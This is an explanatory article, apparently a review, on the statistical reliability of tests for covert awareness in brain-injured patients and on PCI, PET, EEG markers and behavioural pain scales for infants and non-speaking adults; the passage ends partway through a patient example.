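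The rebuilt version of Cruse's disputed 2011 method classified about 2% of new patients as positive, four times the 0.5% that its rule implies. Goldfine's team was therefore right to doubt the calculation. Yet at a rate of 2%, chance would produce three or more positives among 16 patients less than 1% of the time. So either the original patients' recordings contained more artifact than those in the preprint, or the rebuilt method is stricter than the original, or at least one of the original patients was responding. The rebuilt method may well be stricter, because where a paper left a choice open, Gorenshtein and colleagues took the option that gave the fewest positives.

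### Where the false alarms came from

Goldfine's 2011 method compares the strength of the EEG at each frequency between task and rest. It uses the jackknife to estimate how far noise could shift the result, recalculating with one piece of data left out at a time. The pieces were overlapping estimates, several from each command, but the method treated them as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues left out one whole command at a time, the variance was about 3.9 times as large as for independent estimates, so the margin of error should have been roughly twice as wide. The Cruse study contains much the same mistake.

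The researchers wrote the correction into their code before testing it on the new patients, in whom the false alarm rate fell from 22.9% to 0.8% (6 of 722). Among cardiac arrest patients, it fell from 11.5% to 2.4%. The correction reduced sensitivity only slightly, from 98.4% to 93.4% in 61 sessions in which stroke patients alternated imagined movement with rest.

The du Bois analysis tries many classifier settings and time points and keeps the best result. If each of ten independent attempts had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 40% of the time. The analysis also compares the best accuracy in a long task period with the best in a short rest period, and the longer period has more chances to produce a high value. Random noise passed 38.4% of the time. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required a pass on the label-shuffling test that du Bois's paper reports,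 the pass rate among new patients dropped from 24.8% to 1.8%. Du Bois and colleagues use the analysis to choose patients for training with a brain-computer interface, where a false alarm does less harm than in a diagnosis.

In the Guger test, the patient attends to touches or vibrations at one place on the body and ignores the others. The classifier makes ten predictions about which stimulus the patient attended to, each with a 1 in 8 chance of being right by luck, and three correct predictions are enough for a positive result. If the predictions were independent, luck alone would produce a positive result about 12% of the time. This rate comes from the low threshold rather than an error in the calculation.

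All three analyses do detect real responses. The Guger rule detected 36 of 38 sessions in which volunteers counted touches on a fingertip, but it also gave a positive result in 13% of runs when the researchers entered a finger the volunteer was ignoring. The usual check on a new method, testing it on healthy volunteers, would have revealed only the first of these numbers. In sessions pieced together from volunteers' imagery, Goldfine's original method detected all 51 people, but it also gave positive results for 14 of 51 sessions after the researchers shuffled the labels.

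Detection rates can also be higher because the comparison is easier. The corrected Goldfine method distinguished imagined left-hand movement from imagined right-hand movement in only 4.3% of 47 patients with acute stroke, although it could nearly always distinguish imagery from rest in the other stroke sessions. Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that a difference between task and rest may reflect engagement with the task rather than imagined movement. Engagement might be enough evidence of awareness. But the instructions could also make an unaware patient more alert, which would produce a difference from rest. Comparing two similar tasks would largely cancel out this effect.

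### Repeated runs

Doctors have good reason to test a patient more than once, since someone who is drowsy today may respond tomorrow. But if one positive run is enough, every extra run adds another chance of a false alarm. With a rate *f* per run and *k* independent runs, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If each run has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in seven independent runs is 30%. Gorenshtein and colleagues applied the Guger rule to 639 patients who had enough recording for seven runs. None of the patients had been given a command, so every positive was false. After one run, 14.1% had tested positive, and after seven, 62.9% had tested positive at least once.

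Few studies report how many attempts were made to get a positive result. Bodien and colleagues used each patient's best performance with each method on the first day, and acknowledge that they cannot tell how many poorer ones this left out. Their figures of 20% and 25% therefore include an unknown number of repeat attempts, which make it more likely both that a responding patient is detected and that a positive result occurs by chance.

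The remedy is a stricter threshold for each run. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% over five runs, each run may give false alarms only 1% of the time. How much this reduces sensitivity depends on the method. At roughly that false-alarm rate, the Goldfine statistic still detected 95% of the stroke sessions from a single run, while the du Bois statistic detected 16%. The Guger statistic detected 30% of the touch-counting runs, but that figure is too high because the statistic's false-alarm rate exceeded the target.

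Another safeguard is to randomise the order of the commands trial by trial, so that slow drifts in muscle tension or wakefulness cannot line up with them. This reduced false alarms to 3.6–6.0% in the clinical recordings. However, Goldfine's method then detected 17 to 57 percentage points fewer of the simulated responses, and Gorenshtein and colleagues did not test whether patients could cope with commands in random order.

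### How far to trust these rates

The preprint's rates come from rebuilt analyses that the original authors did not check, and Gorenshtein and colleagues did not use the commercial software that some clinics run. To test how much the rates depend on the rebuild, they had two of the analyses rebuilt a second time from the published text alone. The first version of the du Bois analysis gave positive results for 26.5% of recordings, and the second gave positive results for 96.0% of the same recordings. For the Guger analysis, the figures were 8.4% and 17.4%. The two versions agreed poorly on individual recordings, with a kappa of 0.02 for the du Bois analysis and 0.26 for the Guger analysis.

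Much of the du Bois gap came from one choice that the paper does not mention. Researchers can test a classifier on randomly selected trials or hold out whole blocks. With random selection, trials from the same block end up in both the training and the test data, so the classifier can succeed by recognising the block. Holding out blocks cut the second version's rate from 96.0% to 42.5%. Depending on such choices, between one and four of the ten analyses were significantly above 5%. The exact percentages for the du Bois and Guger methods therefore deserve little weight, but the fact that two programmers can build such different tests from the same paper is itself a serious finding.

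Most of the recordings also came from general EEG patients, and only 38 patients had a prolonged disorder of consciousness. More importantly, patients in a real test hear commands, and a voice may change an unaware patient's brain activity or trigger a startle reflex. The false-positive rate in real tests could therefore be higher than the rate measured without commands. Gorenshtein and colleagues stress that they measured chance behaviour and did not show that the patients in the original studies were false positives.

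They tested only EEG, but fMRI has a similar problem. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson reported in *Cluster failure* (2016) that fMRI analyses based on the size of active clusters had inflated false-positive rates.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 unresponsive patients (15%) are aware, and that the test detects 38% of them, the same share it detected among patients who visibly followed commands. It then finds 57 aware patients and misses 93. The false-positive rates in the table are the customary 5% and the rates at which Goldfine's method gave positive results when no command was given, before and after the correction.

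| False-positive rate | False alarms among 850 unaware patients | Probability of awareness after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7 | 89% | 10% |
| 5% | 43 | 57% | 10% |
| 23% | 196 | 23% | 12% |

If the false-positive rate is 23%, a positive result raises the probability of awareness only from 15% to 23%, which should hardly change anyone's decision. If the rate is 0.8%, a positive result makes awareness very likely. In every row, a negative result lowers the probability only slightly, because the test misses so many aware patients.

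The 15% is a guess, and we can't measure the true figure from the available data. In Bodien and colleagues' study, 20% of the patients in a coma or vegetative state tested positive. If sensitivity was 38% and the false-positive rate was 5%, the share who were aware would be (20 − 5) / (38 − 5), or about 45%. With a false-positive rate of 17%, the same formula gives 14%, and with 20% it gives zero. So any estimate of how common covert awareness is depends on the false-positive rate, which nobody has measured in these patients.

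### Do patients who test positive recover better?

Several studies have followed patients to see whether a positive result predicts recovery. Hawkins reports that in Claassen's 2019 study, patients who responded on EEG had more than four times the odds of being able to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day when assessed a year after the injury. A 2022 study by Egbebike and co-workers linked a positive result to earlier recovery in patients with acute brain injury in the United States.

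This is evidence against the view that all the positives are noise, since random false alarms would not predict anything. But a test can predict recovery without detecting awareness. A less damaged brain may be better able to produce a measurable response to speech, and also more likely to heal. Bodien and colleagues found that patients who tested positive were younger than the others (median age about 31, against 45) and more often had traumatic injuries (65% against 38%). A study would have to account for such differences to show that the test adds information beyond them, and even then that information might be about the health of the brain rather than awareness.

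Recovery a year later is also weak evidence of whether a patient was aware on the day of the test. A patient may have been unaware then and woken up since, or been aware throughout and never regained movement. Hawkins reports that about 60% of patients with cognitive motor dissociation do not reach partial independence, and that 15% to 30% never regain consciousness as judged by behaviour. Those patients may have been false positives, or they may have remained aware without anyone being able to tell. Patients also often recover regardless of their test results. Wang and colleagues cite pooled data on 3,290 patients in which 34% to 39% recovered consciousness each year, however long they had been ill.

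A test can also appear to predict an outcome that its result helped cause. If doctors know the result, they may continue life support for patients who tested positive and withdraw it from others.

### Judging a reported positive

Gorenshtein and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a positive result state the complete rule used to reach it, the rule's false-alarm rate on recordings without commands, and how many known responders it detects at that same false-alarm rate. This advice and the other evidence on errors suggest the following questions for a doctor or relative to ask on receiving such a result.

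1. What would have counted as positive? The answer should cover every task, electrode, time window and classifier setting, and the team should have fixed them before seeing the recording.
2. How many times did staff test the patient, with how many methods, and how many of the results were negative?
3. How often does the same procedure, with the same number of runs, give a positive result when nobody gives a command? The recordings should come from patients with similar injuries and similar amounts of muscle activity.
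4. How many people who are known to follow the instructions does it detect at that threshold? A figure from healthy volunteers will be too high for patients.
5. Did the significance test shuffle or hold out whole blocks, or did it treat every trial as independent?
6. Did the analysis compare two similar tasks, or only a task with rest?
7. Does the response resemble that of healthy people in its location and frequency, and has someone ruled out muscle activity?
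8. Did it appear again on another day, under a rule that allowed for the extra attempt?
9. How likely was awareness before the test, given the cause of the injury and the results of repeated bedside examinations?

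## Measures of consciousness that need no cooperation

Command-following tests miss many aware patients and do not work for infants or people who cannot hear or understand speech. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a bedside scale, is also little help with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* cites a study of fully conscious patients with global aphasia, which severely impairs both speech and comprehension. The scale misclassified half of them as minimally conscious.

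Researchers have therefore looked for measures that don't require the person's cooperation. Some record the brain's activity at rest, and others record its response to sounds or to a magnetic pulse. A positive result is less direct evidence of awareness than a correct answer to a question, because it shows only that the brain is in a state that accompanies awareness in other people.

### The perturbational complexity index

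The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, derive it from two features of experience. Any experience differs from a vast number of others and comes as a whole rather than in separate parts. They infer that consciousness needs brain regions that behave differently from one another (differentiation) but also interact (integration). A disturbance at one point of such a brain should spread widely and take a different course in each region.

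When one of their volunteers was awake, a pulse set off a chain of responses in several regions at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief response near the coil, and the PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep activated much of the cortex, but the PCI was still only 0.23 because the regions stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds, and a uniform response doesn't score highly even if it is large.

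Staff hold a coil against the head. A brief magnetic pulse from the coil induces an electric current in the cortex underneath, bypassing the ears and eyes. Sixty electrodes record the EEG. Staff repeat the pulse about 200 times at each site and average the recordings to reduce noise.

Software then estimates which points on the cortex produced the voltages at the scalp. For each point and each moment in the first 300 milliseconds, it records a 1 if the activity is stronger than chance would explain and a 0 if not. These digits form a binary matrix with a row for each point and a column for each moment. The software turns the matrix into one long string and compresses it.

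### Compressing a string by hand

The compression method, named after Lempel and Ziv, reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. It lengthens a piece for as long as the piece could be a copy of something earlier in the string, and cuts as soon as a digit makes it new. The number of pieces, *c*, is the measure of complexity. Here are two strings of 16 digits with eight ones each:

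- 0101010101010101 becomes 0 | 1 | 01010101010101. From the third digit on, every digit repeats the one two places before it, so the rest is a single piece and *c* = 3.
- 0110100010110101 becomes 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 10101, so *c* = 6. The fourth piece cannot end at 10, which has already appeared, so it runs on to 100, which has not.

Longer strings have more pieces, so the last step is to divide *c* by the number expected from a long random string with the same length *L* and the same share of ones *p*:

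PCI = *c* / (*L* × *H* / log₂ *L*) = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* *H*)

where *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

In both examples *L* is 16 and *H* is 1, so the divisor is 4 and the results are 0.75 and 1.5. The result can exceed 1 because the divisor is accurate only for long strings. With a million digits, the alternating string would still have three pieces and score 0.00006, while a random one would have about 50,000 and score close to 1.

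*H* corrects for the amount of activity. It is 1 when half the digits are ones and 0.47 when a tenth are. A string of mostly zeros is easy to compress even if its few ones are irregularly placed, so without this correction a weak response would get a low score just for being weak.

Researchers usually stimulate several sites and keep the highest value, as *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* describes. A patient whose cortex is damaged at one site can then still score high at another. But testing more sites also makes a high value more likely by chance, so the threshold should come from people tested at a similar number of sites.

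### PCI in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI in 208 sessions with 52 people.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unresponsive under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
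| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In the healthy volunteers, PCI values during waking did not overlap with those during deep sleep or anaesthesia. The three drugs act on the brain in different ways, so the low values are unlikely to be a side effect of one of them. Another volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and reported a dream on waking. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* adds that PCI stays high under ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves people unresponsive but often hallucinating. PCI therefore seems to follow experience rather than responsiveness.

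The results in patients are less certain, because only 20 took part and the highest value in the vegetative group was 0.01 below the lowest in the minimally conscious group. Casali and colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating. They warn that a pulse over damaged cortex may produce little response, which would make an aware patient's PCI misleadingly low.

### Setting a threshold on people who can report

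In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues set the threshold without using any patients whose awareness was in doubt. Their benchmark group had 150 members, 102 healthy and 48 with brain injuries but able to communicate. Some were awake, some were dreaming or under ketamine, and others were in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. The researchers counted people as conscious if they reported an experience, at the time or afterwards. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. They chose the threshold using the same people, which makes it look more accurate, but perfect separation was possible only because the two groups' scores did not overlap.

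They then applied it to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7%) scored above the threshold. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%, which is still far higher than that of command-following tests.

A negative result is more informative when the test is more sensitive. Suppose again that 15% of unresponsive patients are aware and that the false-positive rate is 5%. A PCI below the threshold would then lower the probability of awareness to about 1%, while a negative command-following test would lower it only to 10%. This assumes that PCI detects covertly aware patients as often as minimally conscious ones, which nobody has shown.

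Among 43 patients in a vegetative state, 9 (21%) also scored above the threshold. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may retain a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour. They may be right, but none of the nine could confirm it. The benchmark's false-positive rate of zero came from healthy people who were asleep or anaesthetised. A brain with dead tissue and severed connections might respond to a pulse irregularly enough to score above the threshold without awareness. If this happened in 21% of unaware patients, all 43 could be unaware. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, a similar share (20%) of patients in a coma or vegetative state passed a command-following test, but the two tests may not identify the same kind of patient.

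The coil clicks, and its pulse can make scalp muscles twitch. Unless staff mask the sound and remove the muscle activity from the recording, part of the measured response will be unrelated to the spread of the pulse through the cortex.

### Recent work on PCI

Most work since 2016 has tried to make PCI practical. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international group of specialists, the need for at least 60 electrodes and a complicated analysis limits its use outside academic centres. A faster version, PCI-ST, works with fewer electrodes. Its sensitivity was 91.9%, slightly below the original's, and it also gave high values in some vegetative patients. The review reports that PCI-ST has helped predict which patients recover consciousness. As with command-following tests, this link could reflect a healthier brain rather than awareness at the time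 of the test.

Both of the main studies tested patients well after their injuries, and there is little evidence so far from intensive care. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes one patient there who seemed vegetative on bedside examination and on fMRI and EEG tasks, but whose response to magnetic pulses suggested consciousness. The case shows that staff can do the test in intensive care, but does not show whether the result was right. Massachusetts General Hospital began a larger study, *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, in November 2024, with a planned enrolment of 120.

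Infants would need their own thresholds, because the healthy volunteers whose ages Casali and colleagues list were between 18 and 46, and the brain's electrical activity changes a great deal as it matures. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* also reports PCI values for a simulated brain.

### Glucose use at rest

Active brain cells consume glucose. In a PET scan, staff inject a weakly radioactive form of it, and the scanner maps where the brain takes it up. The association cortex of the frontal and parietal lobes, which combines information from several senses, usually consumes much less glucose in vegetative patients than in healthy people.

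Stender and colleagues (2014) compared PET with imagery fMRI in 126 patients with severe brain injury. PET identified 93% of the minimally conscious patients, and imagery fMRI identified 45%. About a third of the behaviourally unresponsive patients (13) had a result compatible with consciousness on at least one scan, and nine of those 13 later regained consciousness. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* cites a later study by Thibaut and co-workers in which only 12% of all patients were unresponsive on repeated examinations and also had low frontoparietal glucose use.

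PET measures how much energy cells use, and cells can use a lot of energy without producing awareness. A seizure, for example, can raise glucose use while the person is unconscious. The scan also averages over many minutes, so it cannot show whether a patient was aware for only part of that time.

### The local-global sound test

Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) designed a sound test with two levels of surprise. The patient hears many short series of five tones. In some series the fifth tone differs from the first four, and the brain responds to the change within about a fifth of a second. This "local" response is automatic and can occur during sleep or coma.

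The "global" response depends on the pattern across series. If nearly every series in a block ends with a different tone, a series of five identical tones is the surprising one. To detect this, the brain has to hold the pattern in memory for several seconds. In healthy people who are paying attention, the surprise produces a P300, a slow EEG wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after the unexpected sound. The P300 disappears if they are distracted, so an aware patient who isn't paying attention will fail the test.

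The global response is therefore rare in patients. Faugeras and colleagues (2011) found it in 2 of 22 vegetative patients, both of whom showed clear behavioural signs of consciousness within days. But Tzovara and colleagues (2015) reported that the brains of 10 of 24 comatose patients also distinguished the two kinds of series. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, also notes reports of false-positive P300 responses, including in coma. Some comatose patients may be aware, but most researchers think it likelier that the brain can track such a pattern without awareness, which weakens the case for treating the response as proof of awareness.

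### EEG classifiers

Slow waves of a few cycles per second usually dominate the resting EEG of vegetative patients. Minimally conscious patients keep more of the faster rhythms and more coordination between distant brain regions. A classifier combines dozens of such features into one score.

Engemann and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on 327 recordings from patients in Paris and Liège. On recordings not used in training, it had an area under the curve of about 0.77. For a randomly chosen pair of one minimally conscious and one vegetative patient, it would give the minimally conscious patient the higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

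A classifier of this kind is trained on bedside diagnoses. Any covertly aware patient in the training data is labelled "vegetative", so the classifier learns to treat that patient's EEG as a sign of unawareness. Sedatives and local brain damage also slow the EEG, so the classifier may label an aware patient as unaware. Muscle activity could cause the opposite error, because it adds fast signals that may look like preserved rhythms.

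### Cortical responses to speech

Researchers can also play speech without asking the patient to do anything. With fMRI, they look for more activity in the temporal lobes than meaningless noise produces. With EEG, they look for the N400, a wave that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its context, or check whether the brain's rhythms follow the rhythm of the voice. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* calls such responses "covert cortical processing" when the patient shows no behavioural sign of awareness.

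These responses are better evidence of surviving language processing than of awareness. Davis and colleagues (2007) found that the temporal lobes of deeply sedated volunteers still responded more to sentences than to matched noise. A lack of response is also weak evidence of unawareness, since the patient may be deaf or aphasic. The tests' accuracy depends so much on the choice of sentences and analysis that no single figure describes them all.

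### Cortex cut off from the world

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) discuss the possibility of "islands of awareness", conscious states that are not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through speech or other behaviour. Their candidates are brains kept alive outside the body, surgically disconnected parts of the cortex, and cerebral organoids (small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells). An emulation without a simulated body would be similarly cut off.

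In a hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. After waking, the child can use the other hemisphere to report how they feel, but nobody can question the isolated one.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after the operation. In seven children, the operation had disconnected an entire hemisphere, and in the other three, a large part of one. After removing segments with epileptic activity, the researchers measured the strength of waves between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second and the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of the EEG falls as frequency rises. Power at frequency *f*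 is roughly proportional to *f*^*b*, where *b* is the spectral exponent and is negative. A more negative *b* means relatively more slow activity.

After surgery, slow waves became prominent in the isolated cortex, and its spectral exponent fell to values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. Recordings from the isolated side matched those of other children in deep sleep, while recordings from the connected side matched those of other children who were awake. The pattern persisted for years. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

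Colombo and colleagues are cautious because slabs of animal cortex and slices of tissue in a dish also produce slow waves when cut off from their usual inputs. The waves may therefore be a direct effect of disconnection, whereas researchers learned what they mean for awareness by studying connected brains. Colombo and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes have experiences during deep sleep and sedation.

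An fMRI study seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy. In the eight whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, they found that it still had a default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. Activity in these regions rose and fell together as it does in healthy people, although the normal tendency for activity in some other regions to move in the opposite direction was weaker.

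Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is easier to support, since Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep. A hemisphere in something like permanent deep sleep could therefore produce both results, and on present evidence that is the more likely state.

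Bayne and colleagues proposed using measures of complexity to look for islands of awareness. Researchers at Liège raised a difficulty with this in the title of their reply letter, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* A high value in isolated tissue would show that the tissue is complex, but inferring awareness from complexity relies on a link that researchers have checked only in people who could report their experiences.

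### Pleasant or unpleasant

None of these measures shows whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. PCI depends on how many distinct patterns the response contains, and the formula does not separate patterns that belong to pain from those that belong to relief. The sleeper with a PCI of 0.46 had been dreaming, but finding out whether the dream was a nightmare required the sleeper's own report. Glucose use in the association cortex, the response to an odd series of tones and the balance of fast and slow rhythms have the same limitation. PCI also seems insensitive to large changes in the character of experience. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports that psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, did not significantly change volunteers' PCI compared with a placebo.

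## Scoring pain from behaviour in infants and adults who cannot speak

To judge whether a patient who cannot speak is in pain, hospital staff mostly rely on behaviour, such as grimacing, crying or pulling a hand away. Behavioural pain scales turn these signs into a score. Researchers developed the first scales for babies, at a time when many doctors doubted that newborns needed pain relief.

### Surgery on newborns without anaesthesia

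Into the 1980s, surgeons performed major operations on babies with little or no anaesthesia and no pain relief afterwards, according to *New techniques, new challenges*. A common method combined nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, with a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the patient but does not relieve pain. A paralysed baby cannot cry, grimace or pull away, so nobody in the operating theatre would have seen a reaction.

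*Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces doubts about infant pain from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics. In a 1987 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anand and Hickey described the arguments for these doubts that were passed down to later doctors. Early researchers studying the nervous system had concluded that newborns react to painful stimuli without using the cortex and cannot perceive or locate pain. Some researchers thought that babies could not interpret pain as adults do because they would not remember it. Others reasoned that a high pain threshold would protect babies during birth.

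The argument from memory is weak, since people can suffer and then forget it. But *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, says that many doctors justified withholding opiates by citing the drugs' risks rather than evidence that babies felt nothing. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (Anand, Sippell and colleagues, 1988) also attributes the widespread use of nitrous oxide with muscle relaxants to concern about the side effects of other anaesthetics. The concern was reasonable, but it left out the possible harm of operating without these drugs.

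Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green measured that harm in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). The 16 babies needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight, chosen at random, also received the strong opioid fentanyl. The muscle relaxant paralysed the babies, so the researchers looked for a reaction in their blood. Levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline, glucose, lactate and several other substances changed significantly more in the babies who did not get fentanyl. These babies also had more circulatory and metabolic complications after the operation than the fentanyl group.

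The body can release stress hormones without pain being felt, so the hormones did not prove that the babies had felt the operation. But the trial undermined the main reason for withholding fentanyl, because the babies who received it did better, whatever the others had felt. Each group had only eight babies, so the evidence about complications was weak, and the researchers claimed only that fentanyl "may be associated with" a better outcome.

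Practice changed partly because Jill Lawson publicised the case of her premature son Jeffrey, who had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) considers such personal stories as important as the research. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports that 13% of paediatric anaesthetists surveyed in the United Kingdom and Ireland in the late 1980s still thought that newborns did not feel pain. Seven years later, all the respondents to a second survey thought that they did.

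### How researchers build and check a scale

Nurses wanted a way to measure infants' pain before most doctors did. According to National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants*, nurses in a neonatal unit asked the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston for one in the early 1980s. In 1986 she published evidence that babies' heart rates and blood oxygen changed during painful procedures. Around the same time, Ruth Grunau and Kenneth Craig adapted a method for coding adults' facial movements for use with newborns. In *Personal perspectives*, Grunau describes how later scales adopted the core facial movements from their system.

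To build a scale, researchers start with behaviours that people show during procedures known to hurt, such as a heel prick. They choose the ones staff can recognise reliably, define a few levels for each, and assign points to each level. The points are added to give a total score. Researchers then check the scale in several ways.

Two raters should give the same patient similar scores. Researchers measure their agreement with a correlation or with kappa. The items should also rise and fall together if they reflect the same thing. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary equally, it depends only on the number of items *k* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of items:

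α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

For a scale with three items and an average correlation of 0.47 between them, alpha is about 0.73, which most researchers consider acceptable. A high alpha does not show that the items measure pain, because hunger can also make a baby cry, kick and screw up its face at the same time.

The next check compares scores during a painful stimulus with scores during a harmless one. A baby might have a heel pricked on one occasion and only wiped on another. The researchers then calculate, for every possible cut-off score, how many of the painful and harmless occasions fall above it. A low cut-off catches more of the painful occasions, but also more of the harmless ones. The last check is whether the score falls when the patient receives a painkiller. This is the most informative check, because a painkiller should reduce pain while the stimulus stays the same, but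 researchers need a placebo group to do it properly.

Here is one widely used scale for each of five groups of patients.

| Scale | Patients | Items | Range | Usual cut-off | Agreement between trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature Infant Pain Profile-Revised (PIPP-R) | Premature and full-term newborns | Brow bulge, eye squeeze, furrow between nose and mouth, heart rate, blood oxygen, prematurity, sleep or wakefulness (0–3 each) | 0–21 | 7; above 12 for moderate to severe pain | High |
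| FLACC | Children from 2 months to 7 years | Face, legs, activity, cry, consolability (0–2 each) | 0–10 | 4 for moderate pain | High |
| Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) | Adults in intensive care | Face, body movements, muscle tension, and either voice or tolerance of the ventilator (0–2 each) | 0–8 | 3; 2 in some studies | Moderate to high |
| Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) | Adults with dementia | Breathing, voice, face, body language, consolability (0–2 each) | 0–10 | 2 in some studies | High |
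| Nociception Coma Scale-Revised | Adults with disorders of consciousness | Movement, voice, face (0–3 each) | 0–9 | Disputed, from 2 to 5 | Good to excellent |

The last column allows only a rough comparison, because some studies reported correlations and others kappa.

The PIPP-R makes an unusual allowance for patients who can show little. Very premature babies react less to a heel prick than older ones, and sleeping babies react less than babies who are awake. The scale therefore adds up to three points for prematurity and up to three for quiet sleep, if the baby has shown some reaction. A slight grimace from a sleeping baby born at 27 weeks can therefore score higher than the same grimace from an alert full-term baby. The correction relies on the assumption that the very premature baby feels as much as the older one but shows less.

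### The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised

None of the scales for infants or dementia was designed for severe brain injury, as *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* points out. Researchers in Liège introduced the Nociception Coma Scale in 2010 to fill this gap. An examiner presses on a fingernail and scores the patient's movement, voice, face and eyes from 0 to 3. The revised version leaves out the eyes:

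| Points | Movement | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or limp | None | None |
| 1 | Abnormal posture | Groan | Startle or reflex movement of the mouth |
| 2 | Pulls the limb away | Other vocal sound | Grimace |
| 3 | Reaches for the painful spot | Intelligible words | Cry |

The levels rank how complex the behaviour is, not how strong the pain is. A patient who reaches for the pressed finger scores higher than one who only pulls the hand back, but may not be in more pain. The score therefore depends partly on how much the patient can do. Cortese, Arcuri and colleagues (2021), in *Nociceptive Response Is a Possible Marker of Evolution*, examined 43 patients in a vegetative state every week for four weeks. Seventeen of them became minimally conscious, and in 13 of the 17, scores on the pain scale had changed significantly beforehand. These changes probably reflect a widening range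 of behaviour rather than nail pressure hurting more each week, although it is also possible that the patients had begun to feel the pressure.

Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain*, tested whether scores on the original scale rise in response to pain in particular or to any touch. They examined 64 patients, 27 in a vegetative state and 37 minimally conscious. An examiner watched each patient at rest for a minute, quickly tapped each shoulder five times, and then pressed the nail of each middle finger with a device that measured the force. The average score, out of 12, was 0.9 at rest, 1.5 after the taps and 4.8 after the pressure.

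Patients scored higher for movement, voice and facial expression after pressure than after taps. But they opened, moved or fixed their eyes about as often after either, so the visual item added points without helping to tell the two apart. When Chatelle and colleagues dropped it, the scale's sensitivity rose from 46% to 73% and its specificity stayed at 97%.

The reported cut-off is 4 both with and without the visual item, which cannot be exactly right. Dropping an item can only lower a patient's total or leave it the same, so the same cut-off, applied in the same way, could not identify more patients. The two analyses must have used different cut-offs in practice, perhaps because of rounding. Dropping the item probably helps because harmless taps then produce lower totals, which allows a lower cut-off without more false alarms.

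The comparison also favoured the scale. The examiner gradually increased the pressure on the nail for at least five seconds and stopped when the patient reacted, but gave five taps whether or not the patient reacted. An examiner who presses a nail also expects a reaction, which can influence the scoring.

### A patient with a score of 4

Researchers have since proposed different cut-offs, which would lead staff to opposite conclusions about the same patient. One patient in the study by Cortese and colleagues was a woman in a vegetative state after a brain haemorrhage. In each of the last two of her four weekly examinations, she pulled her hand away when the examiner pressed her fingernail (2 points), made no sound (0 points) and grimaced (2 points), for a total of 4.

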